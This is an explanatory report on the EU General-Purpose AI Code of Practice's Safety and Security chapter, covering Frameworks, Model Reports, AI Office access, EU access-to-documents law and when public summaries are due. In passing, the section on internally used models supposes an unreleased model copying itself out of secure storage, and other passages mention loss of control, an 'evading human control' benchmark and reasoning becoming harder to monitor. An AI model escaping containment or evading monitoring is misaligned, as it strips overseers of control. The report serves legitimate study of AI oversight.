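# Public summaries of safety frameworks and model reports under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

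## What are the Code, the Framework and the Model Report?

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments that AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (the Chapter) concerns only the most capable models. A company that follows the Chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), which sets out how it manages severe risks across all its models. For each model, it also writes a Safety and Security Model Report (the Model Report), which explains why that model's risks are acceptable. The company sends both documents in full to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. It publishes a summarised version of each, with some material left out, only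 where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks.

### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. These models can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office's rule of thumb is that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps a computer carries out) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. The Act itself requires this training-content summary, which covers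 data rather than safety and is separate from the summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports.

A much smaller group of providers has further duties because their models carry what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an official Q&A, describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and disinformation or harmful discrimination at scale. The definition, in Article 3(65) of the Act, changes with the technology, so a model that was among the most advanced two years ago may no longer be.

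Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for a general-purpose model. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of the relevant provisions, lists criteria for designation, such as the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. A provider that disagrees with a designation can request a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest, if it has objective, detailed and new reasons.

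The compute figure is simple to apply, but it goes out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*, published on the same day as the Chapter, says that the independent experts who drafted the Chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. Yet it cites estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, most of them nowhere near the frontier. It urges the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and look at measures other than compute. The true number of providers therefore depends on what the Commission does with the threshold.

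Article 55 contains the extra duties. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists them: providers must evaluate their models, conduct adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission, and protect the model against theft and misuse. These duties are broad and leave open how much testing is enough and at what point a risk is acceptable. The Chapter offers one detailed way to answer those questions.

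### What signing a voluntary code does

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice to show how general duties can be met in daily practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code from October 2024 and went through three drafts, with comments from companies and civil society. Of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

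The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that companies that sign and adhere to the Code gain legal certainty and a lighter administrative burden than those that prove compliance by other methods. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign must find its own way to show compliance, which may take more time and effort, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

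The Code is therefore voluntary only in a narrow sense. Article 55 applies to every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it has signed the Code. A company that signs agrees to meet that article in the way the Chapter sets out, which includes the Framework, the Model Report and the commitment on public summaries. A provider that doesn't sign must still assess and mitigate its risks, but it has made no promise under the Code to publish a summary of how it did so.

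### How the two documents fit together

The company's Framework describes, at a high level, the processes and measures it uses to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Its core is a set of acceptance criteria, which the company must write down and justify. For most risks, these criteria are systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined, at a minimum, by what a model can do. The company states in general terms which safeguards it would need at each tier and who in the company is responsible for this work.

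A Model Report covers one model, or several when assessing one makes no sense without the others. In it, the company describes the model, gives its test results, explains its safeguards and argues in detail that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company sets its standard in the Framework and applies it to a particular model in the Model Report. An inspector who had only the Framework would not know whether the latest model met the company's rules. Without the Framework, the inspector could not easily tell whether the company had set the criteria used in the Model Report beforehand or fitted them to the result.

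### One model from development to release

Suppose a company has signed the Code and is planning a language model that will take more than 10^25 FLOP to train. It notifies the Commission on 1 March and hopes to release the model in the EU on 1 September.

The company must confirm its Framework, which means putting it through internal approvals, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market (first making it available in the EU). The earlier deadline applies here, so the company must confirm the Framework by 29 March. Within five business days of confirming it, the company gives the AI Office access to an unredacted copy.

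Training continues through the spring. The company's Framework sets trigger points for quick checks, such as automated tests each time the training compute doubles. In July, one of these checks suggests that the model can give a non-expert real help with a step in making a biological weapon. That ability falls within the second tier of the company's scale for biological risk, where the Framework calls for filters on user inputs and model outputs and tighter limits on who gets access.

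The company must always carry out a full assessment before release. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose and analyses each one, using tests, scenarios and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with its acceptance criteria, leaving a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities or someone finds a way around the filters. If the biological risk doesn't meet the criteria, the company adds the safeguards and begins the assessment again. Under the Chapter, it may go ahead only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it.

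Suppose the second round succeeds. The company then describes the whole exercise in a Model Report, which the AI Office should have by 1 September. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days late, on about 22 September. Meanwhile, the company must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. A model can therefore be in use for three weeks before the AI Office has the complete justification for releasing it. The company itself decides whether to release the model, and the AI Office does not issue a licence.

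The filings continue after release. Suppose that in December the company wants to give the model new tools that change what it can do enough to undermine the case made in September. The company must then repeat the full assessment and finish an updated Model Report before the change reaches the market. If the model is among its most capable, the company must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable model will overtake it within a month, or it adds no material risk compared with an earlier safe model. The company must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months from the release. For its next model, it can keep the Framework, revised where necessary, and write a new Model Report.

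None of these deadlines requires the imaginary company to publish anything. Measure 10.2 of the Chapter determines whether it must also publish a summary.

### The dates

Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the Code appeared, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that providers had to comply during the intervening year as well, when the AI Office received information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Some press coverage confused the two dates. The Star, for example, reported in July 2025 that companies had until August 2026 to comply. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first binding requests for information to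 29 August 2026.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. This includes OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the drafters named as examples of the models the Chapter was for and which were all on the EU market by July 2025. The absence of a public summary for a model released before 2 August 2025 is therefore not evidence of a breach.

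In 2026 the EU also postponed parts of the AI Act through a law known as the AI Omnibus. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports delays for high-risk AI systems, which are a different category from general-purpose models. Enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead on schedule.

### Who has signed, and whom the rules bind

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The number has fallen since 1 August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that the first group had 26 companies. The Commission's page doesn't explain the drop. It notes that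 new signatures may take time to appear, which could explain a missing name but probably not a lower total.

Unlike the 21, Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Outlook Business (2025) reported its announcement on 31 July 2025 and its view that the rules on transparency and copyright were harmful. xAI must comply with the Act on those two subjects by other adequate means. For the Framework, the Model Report and their summaries, it is in the same position as any full signatory with a systemic-risk model.

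Meta refused to sign any of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. Refusing to sign does not change Meta's duties under the Act.

The list of signatories does not reliably show which companies file a Framework and Model Reports, because a company can sign the whole Code without having a model that carries systemic risk. Some of the 21 full signatories very probably have no such model, since the Code was drafted on the assumption that 5 to 15 companies worldwide provide one. The Commission has stated that most of the relevant providers have signed, but it did not name them in that statement.

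Article 52(6) of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to ensure that a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of intellectual property and confidential business information. A few web and news searches in October 2026 found no official list, though one may exist. Without one, outsiders have to rely on estimates of training compute and whatever companies choose to disclose. If a signatory releases a model without publishing a safety summary, readers may be unable to tell whether the model falls outside the systemic-risk rules, the company has relied on an exception in the Code, or the company has failed to do what it promised.

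## What does the AI Office receive, and who else may see it?

The AI Office's file on a signatory contains test transcripts, security arrangements, development plans for the next six months, and the company's case that its models are safe enough to release. The AI Office receives the Framework first and, given the deadlines for confirming and filing it, should have it about a week before release at the latest.

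### The Framework

Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a Framework to include the systemic risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, the allocation of responsibility, and a justification for the company's choice of trigger points for quick checks. Every scale of tiers must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) as a template for an imaginary developer. The developer runs quick checks as compute grows and before it gives new teams access to the model or gives the model new tools. One cyber-offence tier covers a model that can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer must have security that would stop most malicious attackers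 from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer must also verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR doesn't regard the template as state of the art and warns that it may not fully comply with the Code.

In the Framework, the company also estimates, for each risk that has tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts made jointly with other providers, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates give the AI Office early warning, but they would also give competitors a rough idea of the company's plans, which helps explain why a company might want to keep them out of a public summary.

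The company also states whether, and by what process, outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model. Finally, it describes how it will update the Framework. Each update comes with a version number, a date and a changelog explaining the reasons for the change.

The changelog matters because a company sets its own limits on acceptable risk. A signatory may revise its Framework before a release, provided it can justify the new criteria and records the change. The AI Office can then see that the company has moved a threshold, and when, but the Chapter doesn't let the Office veto the change. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the protection when it argues that criteria fixed in advance prevent companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release.

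The AI Office may not receive a company's regular assessment of its Framework unless it asks. In this assessment, the company must list any instances in which it failed to follow the Framework, with the reasons. Measure 1.4 entitles the AI Office to the Framework and its updates, but not explicitly to the assessment.

### The Model Report

Under Measure 7.2, the company's justification for proceeding must include details of the safety margins it applied. The company must also name the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold and describe how it decided to proceed. If one of those conditions later occurs, that is a ground for updating the report under Measure 7.6.

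Under Measure 7.3, the company provides all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It explains how it ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. It also estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the risk when its safeguards are in place to the risk from the model at full capability.

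Along with the results, the company must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Unlike a score alone, these transcripts can show whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability, because it refused, or because the test software broke. Random selection prevents the company from choosing only reassuring ones. If a software fault spoiled one transcript in ten, though, five random samples would miss it about 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of five), whereas fifty would miss it less than 1% of the time. The AI Office's right to ask for a larger sample is therefore important. The company must also supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, whether or not it was randomly selected.

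Some of the contents would be dangerous or commercially damaging if attackers or competitors obtained them. The company lists all its safety mitigations and their limitations, which could help someone get around them. It names the kinds of attackers its security is meant to withstand and describes every security measure that protects the model from theft. It also outlines the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capability. Under the European Commission's text, these plans are subject to change.

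The rest of the report gives the AI Office the background it needs to judge the evidence:

- Under Measure 7.1, the company describes the model's architecture, training method, training data and uses, and the versions it offers or uses itself. It also provides the specification of how the model should behave, including the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything.
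- Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. If no outsider tested the model, it must explain why an exception applied.
- Under Measure 7.5, the company reports developments that change the wider risk landscape. One example is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on monitoring that reasoning.

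### Deadlines, updates and smaller firms

The table sets out when the AI Office receives each document and what the company may withhold from it.

| Document | When the company provides it | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and its updates | Within five business days of confirmation | Nothing |
| Model Report | By the time it places the model on the market | Only what national security law requires |
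| Interim Model Report | Without delay, if the full report will be up to 15 business days late | Everything except the reasons for proceeding and changes in the risk landscape |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirmation, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Only what national security law requires |
| Further documentation under Measure 10.1 | When the AI Office asks | Measure 10.1 has no rule on redactions |

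An interim report does not have to include the evaluation results, so the AI Office may have a company's reasons without the data to check them until the full report arrives. Companies can delay updates in the same way.

The exception for national security laws covers any "to which Signatories are subject", not only those of EU countries. American law could therefore require an American company to withhold part of its findings on, for example, weapons or hacking. The Chapter has no equivalent exception for Frameworks, presumably because a high-level document is less likely to contain such secrets.

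A company must also update a Model Report when something seriously undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss, a change in how people use the model, or much better tests. It then has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. This vague deadline leaves room for dispute, because the five-business-day period begins only once the company approves the new version.

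Under Measure 10.1, the company also keeps additional documentation up to date and provides it to the AI Office on request. This includes a detailed description of the model's architecture (the Model Report needs only a high-level one) and an account of how the model fits into AI systems. The company keeps this documentation for at least ten years after the model's release. It also tracks its key decisions on risk, but may wait for a request before compiling the records. The AI Office also has legal powers, independent of the Code, to demand information.

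Small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-cap companies may give less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent their size and capacity make this necessary. They can also ask the AI Office for help monitoring released models and arranging outside evaluations. The Chapter's recitals allow for exempting them from some reporting commitments, but Measures 1.4 and 7.7 do not give them longer deadlines.

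### Models used only inside a company

A Model Report is due when a company places a model on the market. If a company trains a powerful model but uses it only internally, for example to write code or help build a successor, Measure 7.7 sets no date for a report. The Act's definitions determine where internal use ends and placing on the market begins.

The company's other duties begin much earlier. Its Framework must take account of models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with development or use only if the risks are acceptable, and the Chapter's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. According to Commission guidelines quoted by METR, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and the provider must assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously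 from then on. The commitment to report serious incidents also covers the whole lifecycle. If an unreleased model caused a serious cybersecurity breach, for example by copying itself out of secure storage, the company would have five days from learning of the model's involvement to file an initial report.

The AI Office can therefore learn about an internal model in several ways, even without a Model Report. The provider may have notified the Commission that the model meets the systemic-risk threshold. The timeline estimates in the Framework may suggest that the model exists, and the Model Report for a released model must describe plans to use other AI models in that model's further development. None of these sources includes the test results or the justification that a Model Report would contain. The November 2025 version of METR's template partly fills this gap with a section on "internal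 use risk reports", which the August version lacked. The public learns even less than the AI Office, because without a Model Report a company has nothing to summarise under Measure 10.2.

### Who is allowed to read the file

The Chapter's recitals place everything that signatories send to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules in Article 78. People outside the AI Office can see parts of this material if they have a role in applying the Act, and they must also keep it confidential.

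Outside experts may also see this information. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel, a body of independent experts set up under the AI Act, directly, without an open call. Each expert must protect sensitive information as Article 78 of the AI Act requires, follow the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy and maintain suitable security. The Commission also looks at the expert's ties to AI companies, including contracts in at least the previous 12 months.

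Panel members can gain access if they are appointed to a particular evaluation. The Chapter does not give the panel as a whole a standing right to read every Framework and Model Report. It mentions the panel only as a source of information that companies should take into account when identifying risks.

It is less clear whether national authorities may see the Model Report. The European Commission explains that, under the Code's Transparency chapter, the AI Office may request a provider's general model documentation on behalf of national authorities if they strictly need it for their supervisory tasks. This documentation is separate from the Model Report, and the Safety and Security chapter describes no similar way for national authorities to obtain the report. Companies do send serious-incident reports directly to national authorities, where applicable.

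If the Commission brings proceedings that could lead to a fine, the accused company can ask to see the case file once it has received the preliminary findings. Its named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read documents without redactions, but may not share the contents with the company. These advisers might therefore be able to read a competitor's Model Report if the Commission's case relied on it. The Commission can refuse access in exceptional cases if the harm to the competitor would outweigh the accused company's need to defend itself.

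In such proceedings, the Commission can require a company to justify its claim of confidentiality for each document and provide a redacted version. It can also disclose information over the company's objection if it finds that the information isn't confidential or that there is an overriding interest in disclosure. These rules apply once information is part of a case, and a routine filing may never become part of one.

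### Would an access-to-documents request succeed?

A journalist or researcher with no role in applying the Act would have to rely on Regulation 1049/2001, the EU law on public access to documents. It covers documents that EU institutions draw up or receive, which in principle includes filings from companies. An institution may refuse access to protect, among other things, a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation. Before refusing on either of these grounds, it must consider whether an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It must normally examine each document individually and release the parts that no exception covers.

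The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* explains that, for some categories of document, the EU courts have allowed institutions to presume that releasing any document in the category would cause harm, without examining its contents. The Court of Justice accepted this presumption for State aid files in *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), merger files in *Commission v Agrofert* (2012) and the early stages of infringement cases against member states in *LPN v Commission* (2013). In each area, the sector's own rules gave the public no access to the Commission's file and bound the Commission to confidentiality, so opening the file under the general access law would have defeated those rules.

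No judgment cited in these sources deals with AI Act filings. The nearest comparison is a dispute involving the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. On 26 September 2023, a journalist asked the Commission for a report in which the social media platform X assessed its own systemic risks. The Commission refused in November, then opened an investigation into X in December. When the journalist asked it to reconsider, the Commission relied on a general presumption that releasing the report would harm both the investigation and X's commercial interests.

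Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, examined the refusal. She recommended that the Commission assess the report individually, including passages that X had redacted when it published a version in November 2024, but the Commission declined. Her *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), issued on 7 May, found that the use of a presumption was maladministration. By then, more than two and a half years after his request, the journalist still had not received the unredacted report.

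Her reasoning only partly applies to the Code. Her main point was that the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk reports, so a platform can't expect the whole document to stay secret. The Code doesn't require publication of a full Framework or Model Report, and it requires even a summary only in some circumstances. The Commission could argue that Article 78 and the limited access to case files make AI filings much more like merger files than DSA reports.

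Other parts of her reasoning also apply to companies that develop AI models, and would help someone requesting their filings. She rejected the Commission's view that scrutiny of a platform's compliance is a private interest, and found that the Commission can't avoid assessing a document merely because the company might not respond when consulted. A routine filing may also involve no investigation, in which case the Commission would have to base a refusal mainly on commercial interests, the protection of its own decision-making or public security.

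The Commission's internal rules have become less favourable to people who request documents. In December 2024 it adopted new rules of procedure with an annex on access to documents (European Commission, 2024). *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*, by the campaign group Privacy International, reports that the annex presumes documents from procedures under the DSA and the Digital Markets Act to be confidential. The entry it quotes doesn't name the AI Act. But Privacy International also found internal guidance under which the Commission refuses some categories of document without individual assessment, even though the courts have "not (yet)" recognised a presumption of confidentiality for them. The Commission could treat AI filings the same way. In November 2025 two legal challenges to the new rules were pending before the EU's General Court.

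The way companies file can also hinder public access. Measure 7.7 lets a signatory provide access to its Model Report through a link or a secure channel, without necessarily sending a copy. In a separate case, according to the European Ombudsman, the Commission argued that the access law covers only documents "in the possession" of an institution. If AI Office staff read a report on a company's server and never download it, the Commission might argue that it has no document to release. Whether that argument would succeed for an AI filing is an open question.

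On this evidence, a request for a full Model Report would very probably fail, and the Commission would be least likely to release the security measures and six-month plans. A request for a Framework has a somewhat better chance of partial success, because much of a Framework is high-level by design. An applicant would do best to ask for specific sections and explain why the public needs them. On AsktheEU, a website for requests to EU bodies, the requester in *X's DSA risk assessment* similarly argued that not everything about a company is commercially sensitive, and compared the risk assessment to a health inspector's report on a restaurant.

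A web search in October 2026 found no request for a Framework or Model Report, though one may exist. It found a researcher's request on AsktheEU for submissions to the 2024 consultation on the Code, but those documents concern how the Code was written and do not include any company's safety filings.

### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can publish information about a model without seeing the confidential file, because they test the model itself. Under Measure 3.5, a company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version for each systemic risk. They also receive the model's written reasoning, if available, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. An independent evaluator can't depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The company chooses among applicants and must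 publish the criteria it uses.

Evaluators may publish what they find. The company can't take legal or technical action against them for doing so, provided that they don't, for example, deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger public safety. They must also follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. A longer delay is possible only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase systemic risk.

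Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker guarantees. Those who need commercially confidential information must agree to protect it. Under Measure 7.4, the company attaches their available reports to its Model Report, while respecting existing confidentiality obligations and leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. The 30-day limit appears only in Measure 3.5, so a contract may determine how soon a pre-release evaluator can publish. The AI Office can still hear from these evaluators directly if the company arranges for them to report on the access and resources they received.

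A company doesn't have to offer either kind of access for a model it has classed as similarly safe or safer, meaning that the model adds no material systemic risk compared with an earlier safe model. Outsiders can then test only what the company offers ordinary users, unless it chooses to give them further access.

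## When must a signatory publish a summary?

People who can't see the AI Office's file depend largely on what companies publish. Measure 10.2 of the Chapter, headed "Public transparency", sets out what signatories have promised. It requires publication only where necessary, a condition that can be read in very different ways.

### The terms of Measure 10.2

The Measure opens with the words "If and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". "If" means that a signatory doesn't have to publish anything when publication isn't necessary for either purpose. "Insofar as" applies the same test to how much it publishes, so a company might have to publish a summary of its findings on biological weapons but not of its findings on manipulation. "And/or" makes either purpose sufficient, so a summary can be required because people need it to assess a risk, even if it does nothing by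 itself to reduce that risk.

The clause doesn't specify who assesses the risks. It could be the company, the AI Office, a rival developer or a university researcher, and the answer could affect whether a summary is due. The clause also doesn't limit the risks to those of the company's own model. Many other provisions of the Chapter refer to risks "stemming from the model", but this one refers to "systemic risks" in general, so one could argue that a summary is due because it helps others judge similar models.

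If publication passes the test, signatories "will publish" a summary. They may publish it wherever they like, such as on their websites, and may leave out material to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information. The Measure's last two sentences exempt models that add no material risk compared with an earlier safe model. By contrast, the Code's Transparency chapter only encourages companies to consider making their technical documentation public. Both texts appear in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the Safety and Security chapter's vice-chairs.

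### Two readings of "necessary"

On a narrow reading, a signatory must publish a summary only where publication itself reduces risk. Suppose a company finds that its new model can help people disguise orders for dangerous DNA sequences. Firms that make DNA to order can't tighten their screening unless they know about the problem, so the company must publish. If the model instead does better than its predecessor on a hacking test, and the company has added filters in response, publishing the score would not stop any attacks. The company has assessed the risk and the AI Office has the full report, so on this reading no summary is due.

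On a broad reading, a company would have to publish a summary for almost any model that adds risk, because outside scrutiny is normally part of assessing risk. Outside researchers may notice that a test was too easy, that two companies measured the same ability differently, or that nobody considered a particular kind of attack.

The narrow reading is supported by the word "necessary", which is ordinarily a strict term. A summary may be useful without being necessary, particularly when a regulator holds an unredacted version of the same report. The broad reading also gives the word "if" little effect, because a company must always publish if scrutiny always helps.

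In one of the Chapter's recitals, signatories accept that every Commitment and Measure must serve the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and that this purposive approach is particularly important because AI develops so quickly. In doubtful cases, this rule favours publication when the arguments are otherwise even. It does not settle the question alone, because the condition in Measure 10.2 already refers to the same objective. A company that believes publication contributes nothing to that objective can accept the rule and still decline to publish.

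The structure of the Chapter is better evidence that companies must normally publish summaries. If summaries were due only in rare cases, the exemption for models that add no material risk would hardly matter, since publishing a summary of such a model would seldom reduce risk. The exemption makes more sense if companies normally publish summaries for other models. Someone who reads the duty narrowly can reply that the exemption only gives companies certainty in easy cases. Companies may also remove sensitive material from a summary, which suggests that they should handle dangerous details by redacting them rather than by not publishing a summary.

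The glossary also supports the broad reading, but less strongly. It classifies the steps under Commitments 7 to 10 as "governance mitigations" for systemic risk, and the promise to publish is in Commitment 10, so the Chapter treats publication as a kind of mitigation. However, Commitment 10 also covers record-keeping, and listing a type of mitigation in the glossary doesn't make it necessary for every model.

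Companies also need public information about each other's models to follow the Chapter. When identifying risks under Measure 2.1, a signatory must consider relevant information about similar models. Measure 3.1 suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market, and under Measure 7.6 a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can be a reason for a signatory to update its own report. Signatories seldom have inside knowledge of competitors' models, so if every company read Measure 10.2 narrowly, each would have less information for these tasks.

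The AI Office's own review can be enough only if the Office has the staff to do it. In the statement that accompanies the European Commission's text, the chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Safety unit to 100 staff and warned that the AI Office seemed to lack the capacity to follow trends at the frontier. They didn't mention public summaries, but a short-staffed regulator has more use for outside help.

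In the looser wording of Commitment 10 itself, signatories commit to publish summarised versions of their Frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary". In everyday English, this suggests publishing whenever the need arises, not only in emergencies. But the Commitment refers to Measure 10.2 for the details, so the stricter wording there still matters.

On balance, a moderate version of the broad reading fits the text best, though the narrow reading remains arguable. Under the moderate version, a signatory should normally publish a summary when a model adds material systemic risk. If it doesn't publish one, it should have a specific reason. The word "if" would still exempt some cases, such as a model whose only new risk comes from a security weakness that the company can't describe safely even in outline. The Chapter's recitals require signatories to follow any AI Office guidance on the AI Act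 when they interpret the Chapter, so the AI Office could settle much of the question by issuing guidance.

### Updates without a deadline

Measure 10.2 covers updates as well as first versions. When a company revises its Framework, or reassesses one of its most capable models after six months, it must decide again whether a public summary is necessary. Correcting a typing error wouldn't require a new summary, but raising the threshold for acceptable biological risk very probably would.

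The Measure sets no deadline for publishing a summary, unlike the rules on filing with the AI Office. Some delay after a release is understandable, since the full report may itself be late, but a long delay is harder to reconcile with the purpose of publication. If a company released a model on 1 September and published the summary the following March, a six-monthly update could already be due, and readers would be assessing an out-of-date account. The purposive rule therefore supports publication within a reasonable time, but it doesn't specify a number of days.

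### Which models are exempt

The exemption rests on a comparison with a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2.1, a model can serve as the reference for a particular systemic risk if it meets all of these conditions:

- It was on the market before the Chapter appeared on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
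- The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition allows a model from before July 2025 to serve as a reference even if it has never had a Model Report. OpenAI's o3 could be a reference, for example, unless there were reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company may also use another developer's model. The Chapter presumes that the company knows enough about that model if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numerical values learned in training).

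Appendix 2.2 then sets out what makes a new model "similarly safe or safer" with regard to that risk:

- After identifying the risks, the company foresees no materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On lightweight but state-of-the-art benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The tests must cover both general abilities and those specific to the risk. The company may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
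- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown.

The company must allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or gaps in what it knows about the reference.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a signatory released Model A in February 2026 after a full assessment, and the AI Office has the Model Report for it. The signatory plans to release Model B in October, which is cheaper to run and has the same safeguards. The scores below are invented, and the margin of error is half a point.

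| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Biological weapons | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| Hacking | 40.0 | 39.1 |
| Manipulation | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Evading human control | 22.0 | 21.6 |

Model B scores slightly higher only on biology, and the difference is within the margin. The company foresees no new scenarios and knows of no other relevant differences. Model B is therefore similarly safe or safer for all four risks that the Chapter requires every signatory to consider. If the company has identified no other risks, it doesn't have to publish a summary of Model B's report, but it must still send the full report to the AI Office.

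A signatory is exempt from publishing a summary of its Framework only if *all* of its models are similarly safe or safer. Model A became a reference by passing a full assessment, but that doesn't show that it adds no risk compared with some earlier model. If it does add risk, the company can't use the exemption. A single new model that advances the company's capabilities is enough to rule the exemption out. Companies at the frontier can therefore seldom rely on it, while a company that only releases models comparable to older ones might.

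In December the company gives Model B a tool that sends instructions to automated biology laboratories. The benchmark scores stay the same because the tests measure only what the model knows. But someone with no laboratory training could now have the physical work done for them. This is a materially different scenario, so the version with the tool is no longer similarly safe for biological risk. The company must reassess the model before release, as it must for any such change, and must now also consider whether a public summary is needed. According to the glossary, comparisons between models concern a single version, so Model B without the tool may keep its exempt status.

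Without the scenario condition, a company might miss the change, because the list of differences in the last condition of Appendix 2.2 covers capabilities, tendencies and safeguards but doesn't expressly include access to tools. The Chapter usually lists that separately as an "affordance". The reference to other reasonable grounds would probably still cover tool access.

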